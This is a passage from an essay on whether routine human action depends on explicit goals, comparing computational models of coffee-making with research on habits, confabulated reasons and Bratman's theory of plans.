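Hull hoped to derive purpose from postulates that did not include it. In the 2000s, psychologists returned to that project with computer models, arguing over the example of making a cup of instant coffee. People can do this while thinking about something else, yet it clearly has a purpose. Some of its steps also occur in other tasks, as when people add sugar to tea.

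A simple chain of reflexes can't produce this behaviour because, as the psychologist Karl Lashley pointed out in 1951, the same action can lead to different next actions. Someone who has just stirred in sugar should reach for the cream if she is making white coffee, but should drink if she is making black tea. If stirring always triggered the same next action, she would get one of the drinks wrong. Something in her has to keep track of the task, and the dispute was over whether that something has to include a goal.

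### Coffee with goals and coffee without

Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, built goals into their model. Its basic unit is a schema, a method for carrying out a familiar behaviour. Each schema serves a goal, a condition the world either meets or doesn't, such as the coffee being sweet. Two schemas may serve the same goal, one using a sugar bowl and the other a packet. Each schema also has subgoals, such as having a spoon in hand, and these lead down to basic actions like picking up, tearing and pouring.

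Each schema has an activation level between 0 and 1, and the program selects it when that level passes 0.6. The larger schema it belongs to and the objects in view raise its activation, while rival schemas lower it. When the program selects "add sugar from bowl", picking up the spoon is the only step of that schema that is possible, so the program selects it next. Once the spoon is in hand, dipping it becomes possible. The program marks each subgoal as done when the model achieves it. The model was tested on a simulated breakfast tray with 13 objects, and in a typical run it added coffee, sugar and milk to a mug of hot water in twelve actions.

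The model has something like James's fixed end and varying means, since it sweetens the coffee from whichever source it selects. But Cooper and Shallice supplied both methods of sweetening and specified the goal each one serves. Their model shows how goals could organise a routine, but doesn't explain where the goals come from.

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, left the goals out of their model. Their network received the features of the object it was "looking at" and of any object it was holding, and produced one of 19 actions, some of which shifted its gaze. It had 50 units between input and output, whose activity at each step fed into the next step. Botvinick and Plaut trained it on four ways of making coffee and two of making tea, adjusting its connections whenever it gave the wrong next action. The coffee sequence they print has 37 steps.

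In 300 test runs the trained network made no mistakes. A signal for coffee or tea appeared on the first step of 200 runs and then turned off. The other 100 runs had no signal, and the network made coffee in 55 of them and tea in 45.

The network kept track of the task through small differences in the activity of the 50 units. Adding sugar produced almost the same series of patterns for both drinks, but the coffee patterns were slightly shifted from the tea ones. To test whether the shift mattered, Botvinick and Plaut held the scene constant at the end of sugaring the tea and gradually changed the pattern into its coffee counterpart. The network's preferred action changed from putting down the spoon to looking at the cream carton.

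This pattern comes close to meeting the working criterion for a represented goal, but it marks a place in a familiar sequence rather than the outcome the person wants. If the carton is empty, a person who wants white coffee looks in the fridge, and keeping track of her place in the sequence would not give her a reason to do that.

Botvinick and Plaut pointed out that the network nevertheless appears goal-directed. For example, it keeps sipping until the cup is empty. But the cup was always empty after two sips in the training sequences, so "sip until it is empty" and "sip twice" fitted those sequences equally well, just as "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" did in CoinRun. A cup that took five sips to empty would distinguish between the two sipping rules.

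Botvinick and Plaut had a better argument about people. Many routines, such as taking a walk or playing the violin, have no obvious goal, and someone may set off on a walk just because it is two o'clock and that is when she usually goes. They accepted that people sometimes represent goals explicitly, but denied that all routine behaviour depends on it.

### Sugar twice, and cream in the tea

Both sides looked for evidence in mistakes. The psychologist James Reason had asked 35 people to keep diaries of their slips, and they recorded an average of just under one a day. Most slips happened when the person was distracted, and the action would usually have been sensible on another occasion. William James had described absent-minded people who went upstairs to dress for dinner, took off one garment after another, and got into bed.

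Cooper and Shallice produced slips by changing the balance of influences in their model. When active schemas reinforced themselves too strongly, the model drank from the sugar bowl before making the coffee. With too little guidance from above and from the scene, it opened the milk carton and put it down again without pouring. When its choice of objects became unreliable, it emptied the cereal bowl into the mug. A patient known as HH, with frontal lobe damage, had put oatmeal in his coffee mug nine times.

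Botvinick and Plaut produced the network's errors with only one kind of disturbance, random noise in the 50 units. With a little noise, the network kept the subtasks intact but did them at the wrong point, adding sugar twice or putting cream in tea. It was also more likely to slip into the task it had practised more. The odds of cream in the tea were 0.02 when tea had been five times as common as coffee in training, and 0.15 when the ratio was reversed.

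The network also led to the surprising prediction that interrupting people in the middle of a subtask should cause more slips than interrupting them at the end. Its patterns for "sugar already added" and "sugar not yet added" were most alike halfway through adding the cream, so noise could most easily turn one into the other at that point. The error would show only later, when the network had to choose the next subtask. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) confirmed the prediction by having people make coffee repeatedly with frequent interruptions.

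With more noise, the network began to resemble patients like HH. The share of its actions that contributed to no completed subtask rose smoothly from 1 to 58 per cent. In Cooper and Shallice's model, by contrast, order collapsed, partly returned, and collapsed again as guidance from larger schemas weakened. Patients recover gradually, which fits the network better. The network matched patients less closely on omissions. At one level of noise, omissions made up 77 per cent of its errors, compared with 30 to 40 per cent in studies of patients, although they did predominate in the worst-affected patients.

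So a system without explicit goals can carry out a routine and make recognisably human mistakes. But neither simulation captures how a slip conflicts with what the person was trying to do. The man who got into bed had been trying to dress for dinner, and when he remembers this he will get up and put his clothes back on. The network's second spoonful of sugar is a mistake only because Botvinick and Plaut compared its output with the training sequences. Like Alexander's robot with the colour-inverting lens, the network has no standard of its own by which its output is wrong.

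### What the goals added

One complaint in Cooper and Shallice's 2006 critique was that nobody could tell the network to add a second sugar. Botvinick and Plaut had trained a version to make coffee with no sugar, one spoonful or two for three different customers, but they had to train it from scratch on all three drinks, whereas a waiter who already makes coffee needs only to hear the order. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action*, a conference paper, likewise objected that the network could not account for the goal-directedness of human behaviour.

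Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that their critics had mistaken superficial details of one implementation for faults in the theory. Cooper and Shallice (2006) rejected this, and added that Botvinick and Plaut had proposed several adjustments without considering how these might interact. Even so, Botvinick and Plaut's reply agreed with their critics that two interacting systems control action, one for habits and one for goals, and their network was a model of the habit system.

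Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal (2013), in *The Goal Circuit Model*, then combined the two approaches. They kept a network like Botvinick and Plaut's and added 18 goal units: two for whole drinks, five for stages such as adding sugar, and eleven for small steps such as getting the spoon. The network received the current goals as input and predicted the next ones. They compared the arrangement to a horse and rider. The horse walks, avoids trees and can find its own way home, while the rider intervenes at a fork or on an unfamiliar road.

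The goal units made up for a lack of practice. After 5,000 rounds of training, the network completed about half of its attempts to make a whole drink when it received the goal only at the start, and over 95 per cent when the researchers supplied the right goals at every step. After 40,000 rounds, it reached 95 per cent without the step-by-step help. A person learning a new recipe also has to think about each step at first.

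The goal units also let the network make drinks it had not been trained on. It made coffee without cream or without sugar almost perfectly, and tea without sugar or with cream about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. With two sugars, its success rate rarely exceeded 40 per cent. One reason was that its learned routine for using the sugar bowl began with taking the lid off, and after the first helping the lid was already off. When Cooper and colleagues varied the starting conditions in training, so that containers were sometimes already open, success at coffee with two sugars rose from about 25 per cent to about 75 per cent.

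However, in these tests the researchers set the goal units to what an imagined supervisory system would have chosen. The model shows how a goal could steer a routine, but not how a person gets from hearing "no sugar for me, thanks" to having the right goal. The network did worse at making whole drinks when it had to rely on its own predictions. It had learned to predict both "add sugar" and "add cream" at half strength once the coffee was in, so it failed to settle on either.

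People seem to adapt routine procedures to changed circumstances rather well. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, a thesis that compared the two original models, reports two experiments in which people did this readily.

### How strong are human habits?

If people's goals were just well-practised routines, people with enough practice at an action should keep doing it even when they no longer want its outcome, as some rats did. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported this effect in people. Volunteers pressed buttons for chocolates and corn chips, some for one day and others for three, and then ate one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Those with one day's training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days' training carried on.

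In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments that tried to produce the same effect, two of them replications of Tricomi's. In none did longer training make people less sensitive to the value of the outcome. In 2022 Eva Pool and colleagues reported a joint study by four laboratories that also found no overall effect of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that practice produced habits in less stressed people, while more stressed people acted from habit from the start, but this needs a separate test.

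Perhaps the volunteers had habits but also had time to overrule them. Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this possibility in 2019. Their participants practised pressing a particular key for each symbol for four days, and then the researchers changed which keys went with which symbols. Participants learned the new rule easily, but they often pressed the old key when they had to respond within roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds. They had prepared the old response out of habit, and with a little more time they replaced it with the one that fit their goal.

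Habits are easier to find outside the laboratory. In 2011 David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much when it was stale as when it was fresh, although they disliked the stale popcorn. They ate less of the stale popcorn in a meeting room, or in the cinema when they had to use their non-dominant hand.

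Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argued in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven* (2020) that such cases don't show behaviour without a goal. On their account, a habit is a well-practised means to an end. Someone who persists after the end has lost its value may be serving some other goal, or may not have registered the change yet because people pay little attention to what they do routinely. Wood, Asaf Mazar and Neal replied that people usually form habits in pursuit of goals, but that once a habit exists, the setting can bring the response to mind without any goal. The person may then act on it or hold back.

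The popcorn experiment favours the view of Wood and her colleagues. If the habitual eaters were pursuing another goal, such as having something to do during the film, it is hard to see why that goal should disappear when they ate with the other hand. A learned link between the setting and a movement of one hand explains the change directly. And if any persistent behaviour can count as evidence of some further goal, the claim that habits are goal-driven risks predicting as little as the desires Dennett imagines attributing to his lectern.

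But changing hands was enough to stop the habit. Anyone who thinks human goals are only habits has to explain why psychologists find it so hard to train people to stop caring about results.

### Do people read their goals off what they do?

In a 2022 study, Mazar and Wood tracked the coffee drinking of 112 students. The students mostly attributed it to how they felt, such as being tired, but the strength of their habit predicted when they drank coffee at least as well as tiredness did. Like the side module in Alexander's robot, the students seem to have supplied a goal for behaviour that a routine had largely produced.

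Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had collected many such cases in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, they laid out four pairs of stockings and asked shoppers which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, no shopper mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

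Ben Newell and David Shanks, among others, have questioned how much this shows. Suppose a shopper works from left to right, comparing each pair with the best so far and keeping the newer one when she can't see a difference. She will end up choosing a pair on the right, and "it seemed the best quality" may be an accurate report of her last comparison. Position affected her choice only by determining which pair she looked at last. She also could not have noticed a tendency that appears only across many shoppers' choices.

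In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues devised a test that avoids this difficulty. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the fifteen trials, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph, so they knew that the explanation was about the wrong choice.

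Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raises the figure to at most 26 per cent. Most participants explained the choice they hadn't made, with about as much confidence and detail as their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. The team later did the same with jam and tea in a supermarket, and shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

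The earrings can't have been the man's reason. He may still have had one, such as the other woman's smile, and lost track of it when he looked at the new photograph. The experiment shows that people can fail to check an explanation against a memory of what moved them, but it doesn't show that nothing moved them. The choices were also between strangers' faces and had no consequences, whereas a father collecting his child from nursery would notice if he were handed the wrong one.

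The psychologist Nick Chater draws a much stronger conclusion in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that people have no hidden store of motives, and that the brain improvises beliefs and desires as needed. There is no fact about why Anna Karenina threw herself under a train beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks that even if a real Anna had survived and been asked why she did it, she would have made up an answer, and there would have been no deeper truth for it to match.

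The experiments don't establish this, since someone can improvise an explanation of a goal she has had for years. Chater explains people's consistency by saying that each improvisation draws on earlier ones, as a judge draws on precedent. But if a record of what someone wanted before guides what she does now, and a different record would have led her to do something else, the record functions much like a stored goal. Hull faced the same problem when he suggested that a rat's watering mouth might shrink to a trace in its nervous system.

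Johansson, Hall, Chater and others found in 2014 that the made-up reasons affect later choices. When participants chose between the same faces again, they tended to prefer the one the experimenters had wrongly told them they'd picked. Unlike the side module's theory about the robot, a person's theory about what she wants can change what she does next, so an attribution that was false when she made it may become true.

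### Explaining a goal by its parts

Even if psychologists eventually explain all of this in terms of fixed responses, perhaps by single nerve cells, and none of those parts has a goal, the person could still have one. A whole can have a property that none of its parts has if the property depends on how they are arranged. In Botvinick and Plaut's network, the pattern across all 50 units kept a record of whether there was sugar in the cup, so no single unit had to. In the fly's brain and the Sokoban network, parts that follow fixed rules combine to steer towards a target.

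A related worry is that any explanation of a goal must either assume the goal or eliminate it. Saying that someone makes coffee because a supervisor in her head wants coffee explains nothing. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett answered that we can explain a person as a committee of little agents, or homunculi, as long as each is less intelligent than the person. Each agent can in turn consist of a committee of even less intelligent agents. At the lowest level, the agents only answer yes or no, and a simple mechanism can replace them.

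When a person makes coffee, the first committee might include one member that gets sugar into the cup and another that deals with the milk. The sugar member needs helpers that find a spoon, and those need helpers that close a hand. None of the helpers has to know about coffee. When the analysis reaches muscles and nerves, it has explained how the person pursues a cup of coffee, and she still has that goal. Cooper and colleagues' rider is a homunculus that nobody has yet broken down in this way. If nobody could, the explanation would be incomplete.

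Paul Churchland would reply that some explanations do show that the thing being explained doesn't exist. Chemists once held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. When they understood oxygen, they stopped believing in phlogiston, though not in fire. Whether goals are more like fire or phlogiston depends on what having a goal means. If it means reaching the same end by different routes as circumstances require, people will still have goals however the details turn out. If it means having a sentence-like symbol in the head, as Fodor thought, neuroscientists might find no such symbol, and then there would be no goals in that sense.

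### A sentence, a broken kettle and a plan for September

A further question is whether the parts that make up human goals are routines like those in the coffee network. The best evidence that they are not comes from how people acquire goals, how they pursue them, and how long they keep them.

People can acquire a goal from a single sentence. A host who hears "my sister can't have dairy" leaves out the cream, reads the label on the biscuits and washes the spoon that was in the milk. She may never have done any of these things for that reason before. Botvinick and Plaut's network, by contrast, needed thousands of rounds of training to serve a new order.

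People can even give themselves something like a reflex by stating a plan. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer has people turn a goal they already have into a plan of the form "if I finish breakfast, then I will take my pill", so the routine comes from the goal. In 2006 he and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found that the plans helped people achieve their goals, with a medium-to-large average effect.

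People also use means they have never tried. If the kettle breaks, the host can heat water in a saucepan, and if the power is off as well, she can borrow a camping stove from next door. Hull would have said that each step is familiar and only the combination is new. Even if that is so, she needs some way of choosing this combination over the others she could put together from familiar steps, and the obvious way is to choose it because it ends in hot water.

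A defender of routines can answer that they may be much more general than the ones for making coffee. Botvinick and Plaut speculated that even problem solving might consist of familiar, very general-purpose routines. Language models lend this some support, since a network with fixed weights can act on an instruction it has never seen. But such a routine would have to take a description of almost any outcome and find steps that lead to it. It would need to hold that description separately from the procedure for finding the steps, as a satellite navigator does. By the working criterion, it would then contain a represented goal. The reduction to routines might therefore succeed, but only if the routines themselves use goals.

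In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman explained what is special about lasting goals by distinguishing intending to do something from merely wanting to. Someone may want a milkshake for lunch and also want to lose weight, and both desires can continue to influence her. Once she intends to have the milkshake, the matter is settled unless something makes her reconsider. The half-strength goals in Cooper and colleagues' network are more like desires in this respect, because nothing in the network settles whether the cream or the sugar comes next.

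Bratman treats intentions as parts of larger plans. Suppose a woman decides in January to open a café in September. Her plan is incomplete, since she hasn't yet decided where the café will be or what it will serve. It gives her problems to solve, such as finding premises by May. It also rules out some options, so when a friend suggests spending all of August in Portugal, she says no without reconsidering whether to open the café. A habit that depends on present cues couldn't make her turn down the holiday, because nothing around her in January resembles the September opening.

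Much of what keeps her to the plan may lie outside her head, in a signed lease, a bank loan and a partner who has given up a job. Plans also often fail. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. A change in intention of 0.66 standard deviations produced a change in behaviour of only 0.36, and intentions had less effect in circumstances that encourage habits. But the effect on behaviour was still well above zero, and the woman signed the lease because of what she had decided.

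By the following spring she may be making two hundred coffees a day while worrying about the rent. Botvinick and Plaut's network would then be a fair model of how her hand moves from the cup to the milk, and of why she sometimes adds milk for a regular who has switched to black coffee. But it would not explain why she gave up her August for a café that didn't exist yet.
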